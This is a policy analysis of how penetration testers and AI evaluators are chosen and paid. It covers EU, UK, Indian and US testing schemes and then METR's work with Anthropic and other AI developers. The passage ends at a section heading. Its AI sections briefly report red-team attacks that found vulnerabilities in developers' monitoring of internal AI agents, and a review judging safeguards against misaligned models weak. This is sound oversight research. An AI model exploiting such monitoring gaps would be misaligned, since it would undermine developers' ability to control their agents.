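Some governments and industry bodies restrict which testers a client may hire, and a few also approve the test's scope or read the report. Under all the main schemes, though, the client still picks and pays a firm that meets the requirements, so the firm still depends on clients for future work. The schemes mostly make it harder for a client to narrow a test or change a report unnoticed.

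The strictest schemes cover finance. A threat-led penetration test imitates known attackers and targets the live systems of a bank or similar institution, usually for months. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes these tests compulsory for large institutions, and TIBER-EU is the framework for running them. The Bank of England's equivalent is CBEST. The Indian government's cyber security agency, CERT-In, keeps a panel of approved auditors and issued new rules for them in July 2025. SEBI, the securities regulator, has further rules for exchanges and stockbrokers. The table compares these schemes with CHECK, the payment card industry's rules and FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

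| Scheme | Who chooses and pays the tester | Who settles the scope | Who sees the full report | Must testers rotate? | What can happen to a lenient tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA and TIBER-EU | The bank, if the authority accepts the tester's qualifications | The bank proposes it and the authority approves it | The bank, then the authority | No, but a bank using its own staff must hire outsiders for every third test | The authority can refuse to recognise the test |
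| CBEST | The bank, from an accredited list | The regulator names the services and the bank proposes the systems | The bank and the regulator, without some technical details | No general rule | Investigation by CREST |
| CERT-In | The client, from a government panel | The client, after consulting the auditor | The client and CERT-In | No | Warning, suspension, removal from the panel or legal action |
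| Cyber audits of Indian stockbrokers | The broker, from CERT-In's panel | The exchange sets minimum coverage | The broker and the exchange | Yes, after three consecutive years | The same penalties from CERT-In |
| CHECK | The client, from an approved list | The client and the tester | The client, and NCSC for a sample | No general rule | Loss of approval |
| Payment cards | The business, from an approved list for formal assessments and scans | The business, under the industry's rules | The business, and often its bank | No general rule | Compulsory improvement or removal from the list |
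| FedRAMP | The cloud company, normally from an accredited list | The company and assessor, with government review | The company and government reviewers | No general rule | Loss of accreditation |

### How a threat-led test of a European bank works

Article 26 of the European Union's DORA, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, although the supervisor can change the interval. Article 27 sets the standards that testers must meet. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. It covers the largest banks, insurers, payment companies and trading venues, along with the clearing houses and depositories that settle trades, unless the authority decides that a test is not justified. For the most significant banks, that authority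 is the European Central Bank (ECB), according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*.

The test begins when the authority notifies the bank. The bank sets up a small control team, which keeps the test secret from almost all other staff. This team chooses the testers and a separate threat intelligence provider, which researches who might attack the bank and how.

Within six months of the notification, the bank must submit a document listing all its critical functions, such as processing payments. It must justify leaving any of them out of the test, and its board and the authority must both approve the document. This makes it much harder for the bank to keep an embarrassing part of its business out of the test. But the authority knows less about individual systems, so it depends on the bank to list the ones that support each function.

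The control team must also show the authority that its chosen testers are qualified. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each. The firm needs insurance and five references from earlier work. If the authority thinks a firm falls short, the bank can't sign the contract. This veto keeps out incompetent firms, but not competent firms that grade leniently. The references may even favour lenient firms, since they presumably come from satisfied clients.

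The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers must report their progress every week to the control team and the authority's test managers. These weekly reports may do more to prevent testers from softening their findings than any other rule in the scheme. If the testers report in week seven that they have reached the payment system, they can hardly leave it out of the final report. The weekly reports offer less protection against a lowered severity rating, because the testers may not have rated their findings yet.

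After the attack, the testers have four weeks to write their report. They give it to the control team, which passes it to the bank's defenders and the authority "without undue delay". The bank can therefore still read the report first and ask for changes. But it can also disagree officially, because its defenders write their own report, which includes their assessment of the testers' findings. If they object there, the testers' wording stays the same and the authority can read both sides.

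The authority first checks only that the testers' report contains the required information. The bank then writes a summary of the findings, including their severity, and a plan for repairs. It sends both to the authority, which can compare the summary with the testers' report. The regulation does not require anyone to grade the findings again.

### An attestation without a verdict

At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. It lists the dates, the functions tested, any functions the testers did not reach, the documents the authority examined and whether the bank used its own staff. It includes no judgement on whether the bank is secure. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) likewise states that a test does not end in a pass or a fail.

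A bank that follows the procedure therefore gets the same attestation however bad its test results are. This removes one of the main reasons for softening a report, but it also makes the attestation less useful to a customer who wants to know whether the bank is secure.

The bank still has some reason to want a mild report, because its supervisors will see the findings and may demand expensive repairs. The Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test, which may help the bank's staff speak openly. But this separation is temporary, because the test managers later work with the supervisors to interpret the results.

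Under TIBER-EU, a bank can lose its attestation because of misconduct. A test manager may invalidate a test if there are strong signs of foul play, if someone has compromised its secrecy, or if the testers repeatedly fail to do their job. The bank can finish the test for its own benefit, but other European authorities won't recognise it. This gives the bank a reason to avoid a firm that might do careless work, although a test manager would find it hard to prove that a single finding rated medium should have been rated high.

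The long interval between tests may also help. In the earlier example of yearly contracts, a harsh report cost the tester about 115% of one contract's margin in expected future business. If the same client buys a test every three years, with the same renewal chances and discount rate, the loss falls to

0.9³ × 0.30 ÷ (1 − 0.9³ × 0.85) ≈ 57%

of one contract's margin. The next contract is further away, so the threat of losing it matters less. But the technical standards do not stop a bank from buying ordinary penetration tests from the same firm every year, and a bank that did so would regain much of its influence.

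### When banks can use their own staff

DORA lets some institutions use their own employees as testers if the authority approves, but they must hire external testers for every third test. With one test every three years, nine years could pass between external tests. Significant banks must use only external testers.

The Commission counts mixed teams as internal. Otherwise, an institution could satisfy the rule by adding one outside consultant to its internal team for each test, and never be tested by a fully external team. Staff of another company in the same group also count as internal if that company provides the institution's technology.

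Internal testers have no contract to lose, but their employer controls their pay and promotion. They also know how the defenders work, so they imitate an outside attacker less realistically. The ECB warns of a higher risk that they will be less transparent. TIBER-EU therefore allows them only in exceptional circumstances, and not if the institution's previous two tests were internal. It recommends adding an experienced external manager to the team, which should improve the test, although the test still counts as internal.

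Neither rule requires an institution to change external firms. A significant bank could use the same firm for every test, as long as the firm continued to meet the requirements. So the external-only rule prevents the bank's staff from assessing their own work, but it doesn't change the usual relationship between tester and client.

### CBEST and the duty to report pressure

The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* divides the work in a similar way. The regulator identifies the business services to test, and the bank being tested proposes the systems behind them and explains its choices. The two then agree what the testers should try to achieve, such as changing data or interrupting a service. Although the Bank of England calls CBEST a "regulator-led assessment", the bank being tested is the tester's customer. It invites bids, interviews testers and hires a firm that the Bank of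 England has accredited.

CBEST goes further than most schemes in dealing with draft reports. A clause in the contract lets the regulator demand every draft and final document the testers produce, so the regulator could compare versions and ask why a rating had changed. This works only if the regulator requests the documents, and they wouldn't show a change that the tester and client agreed by telephone before the first draft.

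Banks must also remove personal information and details such as system names, internet addresses and configuration settings before they share the reports. This protects the bank if someone steals the regulator's copy. But a flaw's correct rating may depend on one of those details, such as a setting that exposes the system to strangers, so the regulator may have trouble judging whether a lowered rating is fair.

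CBEST, unusually, requires testers to report suspected manipulation by their clients. The examples it gives include leaving vulnerable systems out of the scope, warning the defenders about the test, altering the final report and pressing the tester for a positive outcome. A bank that suspects the testers of manipulating the results must report them to CREST.

A tester who reports a client will probably lose that client's business. In the earlier example, each client was worth about £65,000 in business after the current year, and a large bank could be worth much more. Other banks may also hear about the complaint. The regulator could make reporting easier by asking every tester the same questions, such as whether the bank requested changes and which ones the tester accepted. CBEST already ends with a meeting between the testers and the regulator, where these questions could be asked without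 any tester having to volunteer a complaint.

### India's rules on fees and client pressure

CERT-In's *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025) cover penetration tests as well as broader security audits. They bind the firms on CERT-In's panel and the organisations under its legal powers. The client normally defines the scope and chooses a firm from the panel, unless a regulator or another part of government orders otherwise.

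CERT-In says the auditor's fee must not depend on whether the result is favourable or be tied to a closure report, which confirms that the client has dealt with the findings. It recommends basing the fee on the agreed work and timetable instead. This stops a client from withholding money until the auditor declares a problem fixed, but the client can still hire someone else next time.

Under CERT-In's guidelines, an auditor should report any pressure from a client to CERT-In, but the penalties in the same guidelines may discourage this. CERT-In can put a firm on a watch list for "conflict with auditee", and complaints from a client about an auditor's competence can lead to suspension. CERT-In presumably means to punish bad service, but the guidelines don't exempt a firm that comes into conflict with its client by refusing to soften a report.

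CERT-In can also put a firm on the watch list after a first adverse report that its auditor missed one or two vulnerabilities. That is a harsh standard for work in which skilled people often find different flaws. An honest tester who finds each serious flaw 80% of the time will miss at least one of five in about 67% of tests. If CERT-In applied the rule strictly, firms might protect themselves by listing every doubtful scanner result, which would make reports longer but no more accurate.

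Auditors must send CERT-In the report and standardized data about the audit within five days of the audit. CERT-In can also ask for more information about any project, and its staff can join an audit team at any time. The auditor must tell the client in writing if CERT-In staff join, so both sides will probably behave well while the observers are there. The regular data may be more useful than these visits, because they could show that one firm reports far fewer serious flaws than others with similar clients.

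CERT-In requires a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) as well as a CVSS score. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw. Public databases list both scores for many known flaws in widely used software, which leaves less room for argument. EPSS does not cover flaws that exist only in the client's own software, so the tester's judgement still matters most where outsiders have no published score to compare it with.

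The report must also list its draft and final versions with their dates. CERT-In tells clients to obtain the auditor's working notes and evidence, which would help a later reviewer find an omitted result. But a client that had asked for the omission would be unlikely to hand them over.

Other parts of the guidelines increase the demand for a clean result. The auditor should issue the final report only after checking that the client has fixed the flaws. For some websites hosted on another organisation's server, the report should certify that the application has no vulnerabilities that could give an attacker access to that server, which no tester can know for certain. A client that needs the certificate before it can launch its website has a strong reason to argue about the last open finding, even if the auditor's fee is safe.

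### Long contracts and limits on consecutive audits

CERT-In advises clients to award contracts of two to three years, especially for critical applications and those with many users. This prevents clients from changing firms every year, but it could make auditors more independent, because an auditor with a guaranteed three-year contract can write a harsh report in the first year without losing the second year's work. The benefit disappears if the client can cancel easily, and CERT-In also recommends a right to replace an auditor whose credibility is unclear.

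SEBI's *System and Network Audit Framework* (2022), which applies to stock exchanges and depositories, allows an auditor at most three successive audits before a two-year break. SEBI also bars a client from replacing a firm with another that shares its partners. The institution's board appoints the auditor.

The rules for stockbrokers have been less consistent. The National Stock Exchange of India's older *Auditor Selection Norms* allowed an auditor three successive audits, followed by a one-year break. The exchange's *Cyber Security and Cyber Resilience Audit of Trading Members* (November 2025) set no limit. In April 2026, the exchange introduced a limit of three consecutive years, followed by a two-year break. A broker that needs an audit every six months would have reached the old limit after 18 months, but the new one allows six audits over three years.

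A client can follow both CERT-In's advice and the exchange's limit by signing a three-year contract and then changing firms. The auditor would have a secure income and no hope of immediate renewal, which is probably the best arrangement for honest reporting. But the exchange does not require a three-year contract, so a broker can still drop a harsh auditor after one year.

The two-year break may also be too short. Suppose a tester with a three-year limit hopes to return after the break for another three years, and a harsh final report lowers the chance of this by 30 percentage points. Using the margins and renewal chances from the earlier example, a new three-year term is worth about £47,000 when it begins. The harsh report then costs the tester

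0.9³ × 0.30 × £47,000 ≈ £10,300

in expected business. With no prospect of return, it would cost nothing. A broker could also alternate between two lenient firms indefinitely. A longer break would weaken both effects, but it would leave fewer firms to choose from.

The exchange also bars firms that have done consulting work for the broker in the previous two years, which prevents them from auditing defences they recently helped to design. The older rules barred such firms for three years. Under both versions, an auditor can still hope to win consulting work after the audit, which could make it gentler with the broker's managers or tempt it to exaggerate problems it could later offer to solve.

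### Watching the auditor at work

SEBI's *Framework for Monitoring and Supervision of System Audit of Stock Brokers* (2025) covers a separate technology audit and mainly requires proof that the work took place. Auditors must log in to the exchange's website from the broker's premises, and the website records their location. Exchanges must make surprise visits to the most important brokers, issue guidance on fees, and limit the reappointment of auditors, although a two-year break after three years is optional.

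These controls would catch an auditor who never visited the broker, but they are much less likely to catch one who spent a week there and then downgraded a serious finding. They may still be useful, since some auditors probably have too many clients to do careful work. In its 2026 circular, the National Stock Exchange advises brokers to check how many other members an auditor serves and how large its team is.

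Under SEBI's rules, if an exchange finds gaps in a critical part of a broker's audit, the auditor has to reassess that broker and the other brokers it has audited. Repeated failures lead to removal from the exchange's list. The wider reassessment helps address a weakness in DeAngelo's argument about reputation, that other clients may never learn of an auditor's mistake, because they find out when the auditor has to redo part of their audits.

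### Disputed ratings in other schemes

Under CHECK, the NCSC samples reports, which could expose a firm that regularly lowers severity ratings. A reviewer who reads several of the firm's reports could notice that its ratings always go down or that its explanations for the reductions are always weak. A finding removed before the final version would be much harder to spot.

The payment card industry keeps lists of approved assessors for formal compliance assessments and approved companies for its compulsory scans. Businesses choose from these lists and pay the fee. The industry's council can review assessors' work, require improvements and remove them from its list. Penetration testers don't have to be on either list and may be the business's own employees, if they are independent of the people who run the systems.

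Under the payment card industry's scanning rules, a business normally fails if it has a flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more. The business can object that the result is a false alarm or that another control deals with the problem, but it has to provide written evidence. If the scanning company agrees, it records the exception in its report and must check it again the next quarter. Although the exception is on record, the company deciding the dispute still wants to keep the customer.

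FedRAMP's long-standing procedure addresses that weakness by having a government official, rather than the assessor, decide whether a flaw deserves a lower rating. The cloud company submits a request with evidence, and the tracking record keeps the original rating beside the adjusted one. If fixing a high-risk flaw would disrupt the service, the company has to reduce the risk in some other way before it can leave the flaw unrepaired. FedRAMP has been moving towards more automated checks since 2025, but the idea would work elsewhere. A bank or a large customer could ask for both ratings and the reason for every difference without choosing the tester.

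This procedure protects findings only once they are recorded. An assessor who expects a long argument can still grade a flaw as medium from the start, so the cloud company never needs to ask for a reduction.

### Evidence that the schemes work

No published study seems to have measured whether any of these schemes makes reports more accurate. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* calls CBEST "a highly effective regulatory assessment tool", but the Bank runs the scheme and has an interest in its success. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* described the tests as limited assessments of one moment and recommended continuous automated checks as well.

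The same commentator mentions 469 successful tactics across 13 CBEST tests, or about 36 per test, so the testers were willing to report a lot of bad news. But one attack can involve many tactics, and nobody knows how many successes the testers left out or what they would have written if the regulator had not been involved.

India may offer a better opportunity to compare auditors. The National Stock Exchange receives reports in a standard format that rates each finding and notes any problem remaining from the previous audit. When brokers reach the three-year limit and change auditors, the exchange could compare the old auditor's last report with the new auditor's first. If the new auditors reported many serious, long-standing flaws for the first time, that would suggest the old auditors had missed them or left them out.

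### What it would cost to assign testers

India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) appoints the financial auditors of government companies from a list, according to its *Policy of Empanelment of CA Firms/LLPs and Selection of Auditors*. A firm that turns down an audit without a valid excuse loses 10% of the points that determine its standing, and after a second refusal the CAG removes it from the list for five years. A regulator that assigned penetration testers might need similar penalties to keep firms from declining difficult clients.

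A shortage of firms is a more serious problem for threat-led tests than for financial audits. If the minimum team of three worked full time for the minimum 12 weeks, a test under DORA would take 180 working days. At Pen Test Partners' list price of £1,200 for an ordinary day of testing, that would cost £216,000, before any preparation or reporting. Few firms can spare three experienced people for so long. The authority would also have to exclude any firm that sold other services to the bank, and preferably stop the assigned firm from selling to the bank for some time afterwards. In a small country, these restrictions might leave no firm available.

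DORA lets institutions hire testing firms that do not meet every requirement if they can show that no fully qualified firm is available and take steps to limit the risk. In a shortage, an authority that assigned testers would also have to choose between waiting for a fully qualified firm and accepting a less qualified one.

Delays matter because the tests are already slow. CBEST tests take 9 to 12 months on average. A DORA test with the minimum attack phase could take about 14 months if the bank and testers used all the time allowed for the other main stages, not counting delays at the authority. Attackers' methods and the bank's systems may change considerably in that time. Assigning testers could save the weeks a bank spends comparing bids, but a dispute over an appointment could easily take just as long.

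Tests would also be harder to keep secret if more officials knew which firm was about to attack which bank. The test is supposed to surprise the defenders, and a leak could ruin it. A regulator that collected full reports from every bank would also hold a valuable guide to breaking into the financial system. CBEST reduces this danger by removing technical details from the regulator's copies, but regulators would need many of those details to check severity ratings. Officials could instead read the full reports on the bank's premises, without keeping copies.

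DORA makes the bank fully responsible for the effects of a test, including accidents, which is reasonable when the bank has chosen the testers and can suspend the attack. If the regulator chose the testers and they crashed a payment system, the bank would have a good argument that the regulator should share the cost. A regulator worried about that cost might choose cautious testers, who would find less.

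Finally, assignment would make testers dependent on the regulator. A regulator that wants a larger budget might prefer alarming reports, while one that has just called a bank safe might prefer mild ones. Officials can also grow too close to the industry they oversee (regulatory capture). A firm that received all its threat-led work from one authority would have a strong reason to learn what kind of report that authority preferred. Drawing firms at random from a qualified list would reduce this influence, as long as the authority couldn't quietly remove a firm whose reports it disliked.

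Random assignment did well in the Gujarat and Italian studies, but those inspectors did not attack live payment systems, so a cautious regulator could begin by assigning testers for a small share of tests, perhaps one in ten, and let banks choose testers for the rest. European authorities already hear from testers every week and later receive their report, so they could also record how each firm's findings change between the weekly updates and the report. At present they cannot reject a firm for having a long record of findings that became milder after the bank read them, although they can reject one for having too few references.

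## Who chooses and pays the security testers of AI developers

AI developers generally choose their own outside assessors and negotiate with them over what the assessors may examine and publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes these contracts as individually negotiated and strictly confidential, and notes that the public sometimes never learns who did the work. The assessors with the best-documented terms study how dangerous AI models are, rather than doing penetration testing. Their position is much the same as a penetration testing firm's, because they need the developer's permission for access and usually hope to work with the developer again.

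### The outsiders whom developers name

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names three evaluators: METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems; SecureBio, which assesses biological risks; and Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic was also in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

METR has repeatedly evaluated the same developers. METR's *Updates* lists seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports or systems between October 2025 and November 2026, and three of OpenAI's. It has also run pilot assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, that Google DeepMind had used outsiders but published less about the terms, and that Meta and xAI had been less consistent.

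Two of METR's projects come close to penetration tests. In March 2026, a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee carried out. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. They mainly targeted the monitoring of AI agents, so they provide little evidence about how easily an outsider could steal the model weights. But both developers let METR say publicly that it had found weaknesses in their defences, which few penetration-testing clients allow.

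Developers can hire ordinary testing firms for their corporate security. Brundage and colleagues report that some leading developers use conventional security auditors, such as for SOC 2 audits, but that specialised assessment of the protections around model weights is far less developed. A developer could therefore have a good SOC 2 report from a competent auditor and still not know whether a determined intruder could steal the weights.

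### Few clients, few specialists and a lot of secrecy

A firm that specialises in protecting the weights of the most advanced AI models has only a handful of possible clients. Each of them therefore has more influence over it than a client has over a typical British testing firm, which can look for a replacement among thousands of businesses.

This weakens DeAngelo's argument about reputation. In the earlier example, the threat of losing other clients deterred a tester only if it had about 18 other clients. A specialist that works for five developers has only four others to lose, so the threat would deter it only if about 9% of softened reports were discovered, instead of the 2% assumed in that example. Bigger contracts don't change this figure, because they raise the gain from softening and the loss from exposure in the same proportion.

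Unreliable testers may also be more likely to be exposed in a small market, since the security chiefs of five companies can easily talk to each other about them. But they would mostly hear about flaws that a tester missed, not about reports that a tester softened at a client's request.

Qualified people are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of advanced AI, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, both non-profit evaluators. There are many more penetration testers, but anyone assessing the security of model weights needs to understand both network attacks and the unusual computing systems that developers use to train and run their models.

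Many of the people who understand these systems learned about them at a developer and still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that nobody who leads an audit should hold shares directly in the company, and that everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. If a long waiting period for former employees would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under an independent leader. They acknowledge that this person might lead in name only while a subcontractor does all the work, and suggest that leaders sign their findings, a practice that has improved the results of financial audits.

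Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge these assessors. METR sorts information into six levels, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use code names. Developers would probably refuse access to anyone less careful. But the same precautions prevent one developer from learning how an evaluator behaved at another, so an evaluator's reputation depends heavily on what it can publish.

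Some firms may also sell other services to the developer they test. A large security company might offer monitoring or advice, and a consulting company might help the developer sell its models to businesses. If a firm earns nine times as much from these other contracts as from the security test, and a harsh report endangers all this income, it has ten times as much to lose as a firm that sells only the test. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep assurance work strictly separate from consulting.

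Testers increasingly use AI models in their work, so they may also depend on cheap or free access to a model made by the company they are testing. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant number of free tokens, the units in which developers charge for their models.

### Why a 10% or 15% limit is hard to meet

Brundage and colleagues say auditors should avoid depending on any one client for a material share of their revenue. In other trades, the limit is commonly 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt either figure would suit AI, because there are so few developers, and suggest a higher limit may be necessary.

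A firm whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least ten of them to meet a 10% limit on revenue from any one client, and at least seven to meet a 15% limit. If a specialist worked only for five leading developers, each would provide 20% of its revenue. The firm would have to earn half of its revenue elsewhere to get each developer's share down to 10%, or a quarter elsewhere to get it down to 15%.

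The size of the tests makes the problem worse. Ten testers who each bill 200 days a year at £1,200 a day earn their firm £2.4 million. The smallest threat-led test under DORA takes 180 working days and costs £216,000 at that rate, or 9% of the firm's revenue. One such test a year would keep an AI developer's share of revenue below 10%, but a retest of more than 20 days would raise it above that, and a second full test would raise it to 18%. At a firm with five testers, a single test would account for 18% of revenue.

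A security company with revenue of £100 million would easily meet the limit, since the same test would bring in about 0.2% of its income. But large companies are also the most likely to sell other services, so a strict limit could lead developers away from specialists that depend on the test and towards general firms that hope for a much bigger contract afterwards. The limit also applies to the firm as a whole, so it would not cover an account manager whose bonus depends on one developer.

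The limit would be more useful if it counted all income from the developer, including consulting, and if every tester published the percentage. A specialist that gets 25% of its income from the developer, discloses the figure and sells only testing may well be more independent than a consulting company that gets 3% but is bidding to rebuild the developer's security.

### Who else could pay

Nearly everyone agrees that an auditor's fee should not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues think this rule is necessary but too weak, because the auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring future work or continued access. They recommend finding ways to pay auditors that don't make them directly dependent on the companies they assess, and call for progress by the end of 2026.

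In an appendix, they list possible sources of funding: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk industries, a levy on the whole industry, or a mixture. They found little evidence on how well such arrangements work, so they recommend none of them and call for research instead. Several of the writers work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and an insurance business called the AI Underwriting Company. This is a reason for caution about their case for expanding the trade, but less so about their warnings about client payment, since some of their own organisations might otherwise earn money that way.

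They are most hopeful about insurers and regulators. An insurer that would have to pay for a theft has a strong reason to hire a tester who can accurately judge how likely one is. But the insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit. If a developer buys £100 million of cover and stolen weights cause £10 billion of harm, the insurer bears at most 1% of it, and the policy may not cover harm to outsiders at all. An insurer might also welcome an exaggerated report that lets it charge a higher premium.

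If business customers paid the testers, the people who rely on the results would choose who does the testing. A bank that runs its customer service on a developer's model would probably want a thorough test. But other customers would benefit from the report without paying for it, so each customer has a reason to wait for another to commission one. Customers may also care more about their own data than about the model's weights, whose theft might not harm them.

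A levy would avoid both problems, because every developer would have to pay and none could leave the pool after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues point out that even a small levy could greatly expand the number of auditors. At a rate of 0.01%, a developer with £10 billion in revenue would pay £1 million a year, enough for four tests of the size described above. At least for the largest developers, money is therefore a smaller obstacle than deciding who controls the fund. An industry body run by the developers could give its contracts to lenient firms, just as a single developer can. A pool run by a regulator has the best evidence behind it, because the Gujarat reform included a similar one.

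Donations can also fund evaluators, and METR already depends on them. Its donors include foundations and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it refuses donations made by employees of leading AI developers or at their direction. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. An evaluator with that much money can risk offending a developer. But if its donors worry about AI, it may feel some pressure to find reasons for worry.

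Most small assessors don't have donors on this scale. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their funding brittle and warns that many could come to depend directly on the companies whose products they evaluate.

### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common rules. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers the terms on which outsiders evaluate advanced AI. According to Brundage and colleagues, payment must not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators should also be free to choose their own methods instead of only confirming the developer's. Evaluators who follow the standard make clear who did the evaluation, what it covered,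 how the developer limited access and what restrictions applied to publication.

Under these rules, a customer could learn things that an attestation letter leaves out, for instance that the tester had no access to the servers holding the weights, or that a fifth of the tester's revenue came from the developer. However, disclosure helps only readers who know how to interpret it.

A common standard may help evaluators more than readers. When each evaluator negotiates alone, a developer can favour the one that asks for the least access and accepts the most restrictions. Brundage and colleagues expect standard terms to make this harder. The terms will work as long as most qualified evaluators insist on them, which is easier to arrange among a dozen specialists than among hundreds of ordinary penetration testing firms. But a large firm outside the forum could still offer a developer less demanding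 terms.

### A critical review that the developer could have blocked

In October 2026, METR publicly criticised Anthropic even though Anthropic had the legal power to prevent it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR staff (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

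METR's review covered the behaviour of the models, not the theft of their weights. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that METR reviewed gives weight security less than a page, as one of several ways to block harmful actions. The review is still useful here because METR set out the terms under which it worked, which penetration testers hardly ever do.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. Its comments led to small changes in wording and some improvements to the method, but did not change any of the conclusions. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, so it did not depend on a fee from Anthropic.

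The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR kept its access despite criticising Anthropic. Anthropic had presumably seen a draft of the review when it announced, five days before publication, that METR staff would get much wider access. But one case can't show how developers usually react, and METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. A report that found the risk was high a week before a launch would be a harder test of the relationship.

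METR's terms have varied a lot between projects. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In November, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

| Project | What METR could see | What the developer could do | What the developer did |
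|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four developers, early 2026 | Non-public information from each company | No power to approve the industry-wide report, but a company could leave without public notice | Removed nothing important, except where the report mentions it |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or remove any part of it | Removed nothing |
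| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Remove non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the misalignment review and used it least, probably because there was less to hide when the reviewer read a report and had mostly an opinion to publish. Reviewers who see a company's internal data learn its secrets, so outsiders may be able to check less of what assessors write as assessors get better access. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and a table showing which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

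The companies' right to leave the pilot quietly was a more serious weakness. If a fifth company had joined, seen that its results would be bad and left, readers would not have known. This is the same problem as shopping for a mild report. METR says it did not design the pilot to hold the companies firmly to account.

Penetration testers could easily copy METR's short notes on redaction. An attestation letter could state whether the client had a right to change the report, whether it asked for changes to severity ratings and whether the tester agreed to them. These disclosures would not help an attacker. To hide that a report had been softened, a tester would have to lie to the client's customers, and many testers who might agree to lower a rating to medium without much thought would refuse to lie about it.

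### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. A month later, the company explained how this would work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators include independence, meaning they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

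According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes under this agreement. It can still remove information in a few predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

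That is better than a veto. However, METR's November assessment, published three weeks later, describes a broader right to remove any non-public information. Different projects may have had different contracts. A reader who knew only the October announcement would have expected fewer redactions than METR reported.

In the same month, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). So METR has kept disagreeing with Anthropic in public while working in its offices.

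Before the agreement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such an arrangement could not work because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and the two organisations are socially too close. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

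The studies of Italian town halls and factory audits give some support to the point about social ties, but in Moore and colleagues' experiment, whether advisers had met their clients made no significant difference. Friendships probably matter less than Gyges suggests, and developers' power to end access probably matters more, especially for an organisation whose work depends on seeing unreleased models.

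Anthropic compared its plan to the way regulators place inspectors inside large banks. A bank cannot remove those inspectors because they have a legal right to be there. METR, by contrast, is there because Anthropic chose and invited it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of auditing is premature because developers seldom make claims about risk that are precise enough to be proved wrong. This objection is much weaker for weight security. A developer could claim that three skilled testers, starting with an ordinary employee's laptop, failed to copy a planted file from the weight servers in 12 weeks. An outsider could check whether the test took place and whether the testers copied the file. The test would not show whether a better attacker, or one with more time, would also fail, but the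 claim is far more specific than an assurance that the weights are safe.

### Who would choose under laws and bills

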